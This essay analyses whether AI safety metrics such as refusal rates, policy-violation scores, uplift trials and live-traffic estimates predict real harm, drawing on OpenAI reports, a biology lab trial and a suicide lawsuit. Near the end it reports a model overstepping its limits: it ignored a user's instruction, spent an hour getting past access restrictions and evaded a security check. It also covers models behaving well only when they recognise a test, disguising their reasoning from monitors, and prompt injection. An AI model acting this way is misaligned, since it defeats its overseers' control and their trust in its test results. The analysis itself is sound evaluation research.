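Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two was −0.032, which is practically zero. The estimate is rough because there are so few models. The 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. The results also may not apply to commercial services, which may add their own filters.

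The paper concludes that a model's refusal rate says almost nothing about its vulnerability to harmful requests. That goes too far, because the correlation only involves refusals of benign prompts. Refusals of harmful prompts limit harmful compliance by definition, since a response cannot be both a refusal and unsafe content:

$$\text{harmful compliance} \le 1 - \text{refusal rate on the same harmful prompts}$$

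If a model refuses 95% of the harmful prompts in a test, it can give unsafe answers to at most 5% of them. However, the audit shows that refusing harmless prompts is not evidence that a model gives fewer unsafe answers. Its figures for harmful compliance are less certain than those for over-refusal, because the two language models that judged the responses disagreed more about what counted as unsafe.

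### How often people make each request

To estimate risk from a limit on unsafe answers in a test, we also need to know how often people make such requests and what happens when they get an answer. Few tests include this information. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. 170 benchmarks covered only risks that their designers specified in advance, and 143 used isolated exchanges rather than longer conversations. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

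They propose combining refusal rates with the share of real queries that fall into each category:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real queries}$$

They illustrate this with the refusal rates of an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and query shares from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two of their printed results do not follow from the inputs, so the table gives recomputed values. Both columns of results are per million queries.

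| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Not refused, recomputed | Not refused, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 | about 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 | about 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 | about 11,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 | about 1,200 |

For violence, the calculation is 0.194 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0015, and for sexual content it is 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0090. Swapping the two query shares gives the printed values and reverses the order of the two categories. The printed figures suggest that violence is the largest problem by volume, but the inputs point to sexual content, with a value about six times that for violence.

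The corrected table supports the paper's general point even more strongly. The model failed to refuse sexual content about three times as often as hate (15.2% against 4.9%), but it gave an estimated 130 times as many sexual responses as hateful ones. A developer that looked only at refusal rates would greatly underestimate how much more often users encounter sexual content.

The formula still assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts in the same category. This is unlikely to be exactly true because, unlike the test prompts, many real conversations about violence or sex are harmless. The formula also counts every response that isn't a refusal, including safe ones. The results are therefore better for comparing categories than for estimating how many dangerous answers people receive.

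### What severity adds

Frequency alone can't rank categories by risk, which also depends on severity. A fuller estimate would add up, over all categories *c*,

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_c n_c\,(1-r_c)\,h_c\,s_c$$

where *n* is the number of requests, *r* the refusal rate, *h* the chance that an answer leads to harm, and *s* how severe that harm is. In an invented example, a model answers 9,000 requests of one kind and a single request of another. One answer in 1,000 leads to harm in both cases, but the harm from the second kind is 100,000 times as severe.

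Common request: 9,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 9 units of expected harm.
Rare request: 1 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 units.

The rare request contributes eleven times as much. Weighting refusal rates by frequency alone would have put it at the bottom of the list.

Yu and colleagues work through an example in which harm is measured in money, as the legal cost of reproducing copyrighted text. They start from GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate of 0.6% on HarmBench's copyright prompts and imagine a medium-sized platform with 3.6 million queries a year. They assume that 1% of queries are relevant attempts to get around the model's restrictions, that 0.2% of infringements lead to a legal claim, and that a claim costs $31,591 on average.

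Claims per year = 3,600,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 × 0.002 ≈ 0.43.
Expected cost per year = 0.43 × $31,591 ≈ $13,600.

A failure rate well below 1% can therefore still cost a company thousands of dollars a year. The 1% figure is probably too high, because it counts every query that looks like an attempt to get around restrictions, whatever the query asks for. Yu and colleagues present the result only as an order of magnitude. Writing out the calculation lets critics replace any of its five numbers, which they can't do with a refusal rate alone.

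They also applied this approach to conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, two models gave inadequate responses equally often, 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the more widely used model, mainly because it had an estimated 59% of the use and the other had 3%. Neither the rate of inadequate responses nor the estimated burden is a count of people harmed.

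### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains its models to handle risky requests, which also changed what a safety test has to measure. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, says that earlier training taught models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on the request. This works poorly for subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one dangerous. OpenAI replaced this approach with safe completions, which trains the model to be as helpful as it can within the safety policy, even if the user's purpose is unclear.

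The main metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of responses that do not violate OpenAI's policy. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests that could serve good or bad purposes.

| | Refuses | Gives a safe answer | Gives an unsafe answer | Refusal rate | Not unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to refuse | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 70% |
| Model trained for safe completions | 10 | 85 | 5 | 10% | 95% |

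In this invented example, the second model's refusal rate is 50 percentage points lower than the first's, but it gives only 5 unsafe answers, compared with 30 from the first. Someone who tracked only refusals would conclude that the second model was much more dangerous.

OpenAI reports that the new approach improved safety, especially on dual-use requests, and made the remaining failures less severe and the models more helpful. When testers tried known tricks for getting around restrictions on non-violent crime, 0.5% of the GPT-5 reasoning model's responses were unsafe, compared with 1.5% for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI also said that its standard test had become too easy to show small changes in safety, and introduced a harder one based on realistic conversations.

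On this harder test, the faster GPT-5 model did better than GPT-4o on illicit requests but worse on threatening hate and on sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the responses behind the sexual exploitation result and judged the violations to be of low severity. The metric doesn't measure severity, which is important for interpreting the drop.

Measuring outputs brings the metric closer to harm but makes scoring harder. A grader can often recognise a refusal from its wording, but deciding whether a technical answer contains dangerous detail may take an expert. OpenAI uses language models as graders and its own policy as the standard. As with a refusal rate, a model can score well by refusing everything, so the metric needs to be paired with a measure of helpfulness. An answer that breaks the policy may also give the user only information they could find in a library book.

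### Uplift over other sources

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a system than with the means they would otherwise have used. For a task that people either complete or don't, it is

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

If 30% of people succeed with a model and 28% succeed with a search engine, the uplift is 2 percentage points, however alarming the model's answers look. Researchers sometimes report a ratio instead (30 / 28, or about 1.07). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research institute RAND uses "uplift" for any improvement in human performance from AI, while OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model. Only the comparison with people who lack the model is relevant to whether refusing requests prevents harm.

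The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the model. Without random assignment, people who choose to use AI may do better because they are more skilled or motivated. Even in a trial, people without official access may use AI anyway, or the developer may change the model halfway through.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

The largest published trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for Active Site, a research organisation, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and language models (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and worked alone on five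 tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and staff assessed the results without knowing who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. The table compares the result with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial and what experts and experienced forecasters predicted.

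| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. With so few successes, the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +7 points. The result is hard to reconcile with the 15-point gain forecasters expected, at least for these people and models, but access to the models could still have doubled a small chance of success. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

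Other results suggest some benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimate that language models would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

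### Written tests of dangerous knowledge

Written tests had suggested that the models would help much more. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that employed one of the trial's senior authors, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But the trial group with access to o3 was no more likely to complete the core tasks.

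The written test measures whether a model can answer an expert's well-formed questions, but the safety claim is about what a novice can do with the model in a laboratory. A novice may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to the models never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture.

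Language models do help novices a lot with tasks done on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written and computer-based biology tasks to 57 biology novices, 10 without scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Most participants (89.6%) also reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that answering questions about a procedure is weak evidence of being able to carry it out.

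A model that scores badly on a written test of basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through it, provided the testers tried seriously to get its best performance. Companies used to rule out danger this way, but METR points out that they no longer can, because models now beat experts on most of these tests. These high scores don't measure how large the danger is.

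### Whether the result still holds

The trial tested the leading models of mid-2025: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. These models are now well over a year old. Using the result to argue that current models are safe would require the fifth premise, that the evidence still holds after changes, and there are reasons to doubt that premise.

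Many people thought the models failed to help more because novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from experience. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. If wrong answers were a large part of the problem, newer models may have removed that part. But the study compared only advice, so it can't show how many more novices would succeed with newer models.

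*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues, 2026), also written for SecureBio, argues more generally that lack of laboratory experience is weak protection, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The trial offers some support for this, as more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, far more than the researchers had expected. But very few in either group completed all the core tasks, which suggests that the remaining steps were a serious obstacle for novices in 2025.

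No published laboratory trial appears to have tested the 2026 models yet. The closest comparison is from another field, cybersecurity. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* randomly gave half of its 157 participants access to AI for cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, and compared people at different skill levels. It found limited evidence of uplift, but the models were again from 2025, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

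Laboratory trials are slow compared with the pace of new model releases. METR says four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. It proposes repeating such trials about every six months to check how useful the faster written tests are. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading written test of biology.

### From uplift to the value of refusing

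A trial like this could also overestimate or underestimate uplift outside the laboratory. Real users might have more time to learn how to get good answers, or better tools built around the models. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and separate, partly simplified tasks, whereas someone acting alone would have to obtain materials and combine every step. The trial also covered only novices. Experts could gain more, because they know what to ask and can spot wrong answers, or less, because they need less help.

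Hong and colleagues ran the trial with the models' safety classifiers switched off, so it measures what the models could contribute but not how much of that contribution refusals would prevent. Measuring that would require a third group using the same models with the safeguards that the public versions have.

Suppose that 7% of people succeed with the internet alone, 20% with an unprotected model and 12% with a protected one.

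Uplift is 13 points without safeguards (20% − 7%) and 5 points with them (12% − 7%), so the safeguards prevent 8 points of uplift.

In this example, the safeguards prevent about 60% of the uplift (8 / 13). Evaluators could not infer this from the protected model's refusal rate on a set of test prompts, whether that rate was 50% or 99%, because a user who is refused can rephrase the request, use another model or look the answer up.

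## Whether test prompts predict behaviour in use

A rate of refusals or safe answers depends on the prompts chosen for the test. A developer who cites it as evidence about a chatbot's conversations with the public relies on the third premise, that the test resembles use. Conversations about suicide and self-harm allow an unusually clear check of this premise, because OpenAI has published scores for the same model on an easy and a hard test set and has since estimated how its models respond in live traffic.

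### GPT-4o on two self-harm tests

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a safety report on two open-weight models, also gives scores on two test sets for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The standard set contains requests for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The harder set, called Production Benchmarks, contains less straightforward conversations with many turns. Both use OpenAI's not_unsafe metric, which counts policy violations, not refusals. The standard set has one score for self-harm, while the harder set has separate scores for users who say they intend to harm themselves and users who ask for instructions.

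| Model | Standard set | Harder set: intent | Harder set: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.849 | 0.735 |
| o4-mini | 1.000 | 0.862 | 0.901 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.995 | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.984 | 0.893 | 0.899 |

GPT-4o and o4-mini both have perfect scores on the standard set, but on the harder conversations about instructions, GPT-4o's responses broke the policy 26.5% of the time and o4-mini's 9.9%. The larger gpt-oss model did slightly worse than both on the standard set and better than both on the harder one. The standard set was saturated, so it could not show which model was safer. A model with a perfect score on 200 prompts could also still fail on up to 1.5% of prompts of that kind (at 95% confidence).

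The two sets differ in difficulty as well as length, so the drop from 1.000 to 0.735 may not be due to conversation length alone.

| | Straightforward requests | Difficult requests |
|---|---|---|
| Short exchange | 1.000 | No score |
| Long conversation | No score | 0.735 |

If GPT-4o scored 0.75 on difficult requests in short exchanges, difficulty would explain nearly all of the drop. If it scored 0.98, conversation length would explain most of it. A tester could try to estimate this score by giving the model only the last message of each long conversation. But some requests are dangerous only because of what the user said earlier, and answering them in isolation might not break any policy.

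OpenAI built the harder set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. GPT-4o's score of 0.735 therefore doesn't mean that it failed in 26.5% of ordinary conversations about self-harm. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about self-harm and it responds unsafely to 100 of them, a failure rate of 1%. A tester who collects the 400 hardest conversations, including all 100 failures, will measure a failure rate of 25%.

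The lower score still refutes the claim that GPT-4o never gives unsafe responses about self-harm, however rare those responses were in practice.

### The Raine lawsuit

These two scores are now part of a court case. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that GPT-4o fostered a psychological dependence in Adam and then encouraged and instructed him, and that OpenAI designed the product defectively and sold it without proper warnings (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

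In their *First Amended Complaint*, the family contrast GPT-4o's perfect score with the 73.5%. They infer that OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely on single prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations. They allege that by doing so the company "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores" and concealed a danger it knew about.

The family's criticism of the perfect score is sound, because a test without long conversations gives little support to a claim about long conversations. But the figures don't establish the rest of the family's argument. The family infer how OpenAI tested GPT-4o before its 2024 launch from a comparison it published in 2025. They also treat the 73.5% as the result of a more realistic test, without allowing for how OpenAI selected the conversations.

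The scores may not apply to the version of GPT-4o that Adam used. OpenAI took its comparison scores from the latest versions of its live models as of summer 2025. That spring, it had withdrawn one version of GPT-4o for being sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users.

According to Hendrix, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that no conversation ended as a result. If this is true, better detection alone would not have helped, just as earlier detection would not have helped in the Tempe crash.

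On the day the family sued, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that the safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI explained that a model might at first refer someone to a crisis line but, after many messages, give an answer that its training should prevent. This is evidence that conversation length itself matters, which the two test scores could not show. OpenAI did not say how often this happens or when it found out. The family present the statement as an admission that OpenAI had known about the problem and hidden it.

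OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued in its court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had significant risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also attributed the harm to his "misuse" of the product, in a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and said its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

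More than 100 referrals to help show that one safeguard often worked, but they do not rule out harmful responses elsewhere in the same conversations. The argument about misuse raises a separate issue, whether a safety claim covers prohibited uses. OpenAI's self-harm tests consist of requests its policies restrict, so their scores could not support a claim that excluded such requests.

No court appears to have ruled on the allegations yet. A procedural order in February 2026 in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped Raine with eleven other suits against OpenAI and paused them pending the assignment of a trial judge. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October 2026.

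### A missing test at GPT-5's launch

A test set can also leave out a whole category of conversation. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had no published benchmark for users showing signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI said at the time that emotional distress was hard to measure, partly because it seemed rare in conversations. Later that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The reduction was relative to the older model, so it did not show how often either model responded badly.

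Two months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test for these conversations and applied it retrospectively to the August model, which scored 0.273. An updated version, released on 3 October, scored 0.926. On another new test, for unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot, the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976. None of the scores in the launch report had shown either weakness.

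The 0.273 probably exaggerates how badly the August model did, because OpenAI again built the tests around cases that existing models handled poorly. This selection can also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose an old and a new version each fail in 10 of the same 1,000 conversations, with only two failures in common. On a test made from the old version's 10 failures, the old version scores 0% and the new one 80%, although they are equally safe across the 1,000 conversations.

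OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two other measures of the same update. One is an estimate from live traffic, and for the other, psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. The first column of figures below is calculated from the automated test scores. For example, the failure rate on the mental health test fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%.

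| Fall in unsatisfactory responses | Automated test | Live traffic | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

All three measures suggest that the update helped, which is much better evidence than the automated test alone. But the size of the improvement varies between them, especially on the two new tests. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the other two measures use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. If the August version was already better than GPT-4o, the clinicians might have found an even smaller improvement had they compared the update with that version.

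None of the three is a perfect standard for judging the others. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The estimates from live traffic depend on finding very rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that found 90 of those 100 but also flagged 0.1% of all other messages would wrongly flag about 1,000 messages per million.

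Correctly flagged = 90.
Wrongly flagged ≈ 1,000.
Share of flagged messages that are relevant = 90 / 1,090 ≈ 8%.

A small change in the detector could alter which conversations count towards the estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on its figures for rare events.

### Replacing saturated tests

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it would soon stop publishing the saturated standard set. Replacing it makes sense, but readers then can't follow one score from model to model. The same problem arose in March 2026, when OpenAI replaced its test of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) with a harder one that uses whole conversations.

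Even the longer conversations in the harder set were limited, because the scores covered only the model's final response in a fixed dialogue. Nothing the model did could change what the user wrote next.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how they work. A simulated user responds to what the model writes, so one poor answer can lead to another. The conversations cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 did better than its earlier models in all of these tests.

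The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, not the share of conversations without a violation. Suppose a model writes 50 messages in each of 100 conversations, and 50 of those 5,000 messages break the policy. Its score is 99%, whether those 50 messages are all in one conversation or spread across 50. If each message had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, about 39 of the 100 conversations would contain at least one violation.

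### Testing on ordinary traffic

The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so these scores aren't ordinary failure rates either. To estimate ordinary rates before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the final response in each. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's responses would comply with the harassment policy, or about 466 violations per million. For comparison, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.706 on the difficult conversations about threatening harassment. The models and categories differ, but the gap is so wide that most of it probably comes from the choice of conversations.

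A very high score on ordinary traffic can hide a serious problem with a rare kind of conversation. Suppose that 0.05% of a model's responses are to people at risk of suicide, that 5% of those responses are unsafe, and that all its other responses are safe. Its overall score is 99.9975%. If 20% of its responses to people at risk were unsafe, its score would still be 99.99%.

A test on representative traffic therefore estimates how often violations happen, while a test on difficult conversations helps find the circumstances in which they happen, so neither can replace the other. OpenAI uses representative traffic mainly to check for large increases in bad behaviour, and says the method worked for this in earlier research. The replay is limited because the earlier part of each conversation contains GPT-5.2's responses, and a user might have reacted differently to the new model.

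In one case, a test on fixed messages predicted the change in live traffic quite well. In OpenAI's tests before the launch of GPT-5, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new default model, a reduction of 64%. In an early trial of the new model with some users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The fixed messages resembled real traffic, which may explain the agreement. This supports using the test to predict changes in sycophancy, although it is only one comparison and OpenAI called the live results preliminary.

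### From better responses to less harm

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addressed a risk that no test of a single conversation can detect. A person may show signs of distress in one conversation and make a harmless-looking request in another. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes about serious safety concerns and uses them in later conversations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, tests spanning several conversations showed a 39% improvement in safe responses about suicide and self-harm.

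In long single conversations, the improvement was 50%. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting score. Rises from 40% to 60% safe responses and from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but unsafe responses would fall by a third in the first case and by three quarters in the second.

None of these OpenAI reports checks whether the changes reduced harm to users. The automated tests measure whether responses follow OpenAI's policies, the clinicians judged whether responses were desirable, and the traffic estimates count unsatisfactory responses. A recommended response gets the same score whether the user then calls a crisis line or closes the chat and looks for an answer elsewhere. The fourth premise, that the measured property governs harm, is plausible here because clinicians helped define a good response, but these scores do not test it.

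The check would be difficult, since suicide has many causes and OpenAI would need private information about what happened to people after they logged off. But many people are involved. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That share of the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026 would be about 1.35 million people.

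### From text to actions

A safe text response is weaker evidence of safe behaviour in agents, which are models that use tools to edit files, send messages or run programs. An agent might refuse a request to describe a harmful action, but take a similar action during a legitimate task without being asked to.

OpenAI tests a model's actions separately from its text. For GPT-5.4, it measured whether the model avoided deleting users' work and whether it asked for confirmation before risky steps. It also tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. GPT-5.4 resisted these attacks better than its predecessor when they came through email, but slightly worse when they came through other software functions. OpenAI warns that the test attacks came from the same data as the training examples, so the results don't show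 how the model would handle new attacks.

Tests of actions can miss failures too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff began using a model that could work on its own for long periods. In one task, a user told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the instructions for the public competition it was working on said to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the competition's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and published the results.

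Earlier models had failed to get past such restrictions and given up. A test that only checked whether the results stayed private would have counted this as good behaviour. But those models might have stayed within the restrictions only because they lacked the persistence or skill to get past them. If so, their good scores reflected a lack of ability rather than a willingness to obey, and gave no reason to expect a more capable model to stay within the restrictions.

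In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and got around a security check that had blocked it. OpenAI observed that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the result. This is a problem for any test that scores responses or actions one at a time, however many it scores.

OpenAI paused use of the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained it to keep to instructions over longer periods, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. It reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This directly supports the third premise, though OpenAI gives no figures. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command that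 would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out, and the low rating may partly reflect that.

### Models that recognise a test

A model could also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. Suppose it misbehaves in a share *f* of some kind of situation, recognises a share *r* of the tests for it, and always behaves well when it does. Then

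$$\text{failure rate in the test} = (1-r)\,f$$

If a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, testers will measure a failure rate of 2%. Harder tests wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a hard and unusual scenario may be easier to recognise as a test.

A change in behaviour between two settings doesn't prove that a model has recognised a test, because the model could just be sensitive to wording. That could also explain the results for the models whose refusal rates changed with the background instructions in the protein-design study by Weidener and colleagues.

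Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. This check would be less useful if models could disguise their reasoning when they knew someone was monitoring it. OpenAI therefore measures how well its models can control their reasoning when told to, using more than 13,000 tasks with added rules such as writing the reasoning only in lowercase. GPT-5.4 followed the rule 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2.

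The figure is some reassurance that GPT-5.4 can't easily disguise long reasoning. It doesn't carry over to tasks that need little reasoning, because shorter reasoning is easier for a model to control. The test also doesn't measure whether the model recognises tests, and a model that did recognise one could behave well without hiding anything.

OpenAI also tested how well a second model, the monitor, could detect misbehaviour by reading GPT-5.4's reasoning. Results were much worse than for the original GPT-5 in two groups of tests, one of them about scheming. After reading examples, OpenAI's researchers concluded that much of the decline probably came from faults in the tests. In the scheming tests, for instance, the monitor often flagged behaviour as generally suspicious when the grader was checking for one specific kind of misconduct. OpenAI plans to leave both groups out of its safety reports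 until it has corrected them.

The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI published both the poor results and its reasons for doubting them. But GPT-5.4's reasoning was also much shorter in these two groups, and monitors generally do worse when they have less reasoning to read, so part of the decline may be real. Dropping a test after a poor result is riskier than retiring a saturated one, because until the corrected versions are ready, the reports will not show whether the problem has continued.

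## When improving a metric does not reduce harm

OpenAI scores its models' responses because it can't easily observe what happens to users afterwards. These scores are what statisticians call a surrogate, a measure used in place of the outcome people care about. A surrogate can predict harm well and still be a poor guide to reducing it, because a change that improves the surrogate may also cause harm in another way. A trial of heart drugs in the 1980s is the best-known example.

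### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a plausible mechanism, in which the extra beats turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Doctors therefore had reason to expect that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives.

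The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients with at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and mild symptoms or none, first tried one or more of three drugs. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, so by the surrogate measure the treatment had worked for these patients. Only they entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

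The table gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Died of arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Died of any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial and continued with the third drug, moricizine. In the final count for the first two drugs, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (summarised in Journal Watch, 1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused most of the extra deaths, and the investigators could not explain why.

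The result shows that suppressing extra beats with these two drugs did not save these patients, but extra beats may still predict death. The preliminary report warned that it was not known whether the result applied to other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended it to conditions the trial had not studied, such as stable coronary artery disease. The third premise, that the test resembles use, is as necessary for an alarming result as for a reassuring one.

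### A worked example

Suppose 1% of people with a good surrogate value are harmed, compared with 2% of people with a bad one. An intervention raises the share of people with a good value from 50% to 90%, but it also raises everyone's risk of harm by one percentage point through another route.

| | Without the intervention | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a good surrogate | 50% | 90% |
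| Harm when the surrogate is good | 1% | 2% |
| Harm when the surrogate is bad | 2% | 3% |
| Total harm | 1.5% | 2.1% |

The total without it is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.5%, and the total with it is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 3% = 2.1%.

The surrogate predicts harm in both groups, since people with a good value always have a risk one percentage point lower than the rest. But total harm rises to 2.1%, whereas it would have fallen to 1.1% if the risks had stayed at 1% and 2%. The improvement in the surrogate lowers harm by 0.4 percentage points, so the intervention reduces total harm only if the other route adds less than that.

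### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A surrogate can replace the true outcome in a comparison of treatments only if a test of whether the treatments affect the surrogate is also a valid test of whether they affect the outcome. Prentice turned this into conditions that researchers can check against data. In simplified notation, the two main ones are

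$$\lambda(t \mid S, x) = \lambda(t \mid S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda(t \mid S) \neq \lambda(t)$$

where λ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time *t*, *S* is the surrogate's history up to then, and *x* is the treatment. The equation means that once we know a person's surrogate values, knowing their treatment tells us nothing more about their risk. The inequality means that the surrogate has to predict the outcome. (Prentice also excludes cases in which a treatment's effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly in the average risk.)

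The equation requires the intervention to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. The surrogate in the worked example predicts harm but violates the equation, because people with a good surrogate value have a 1% risk without the intervention and a 2% risk with it.

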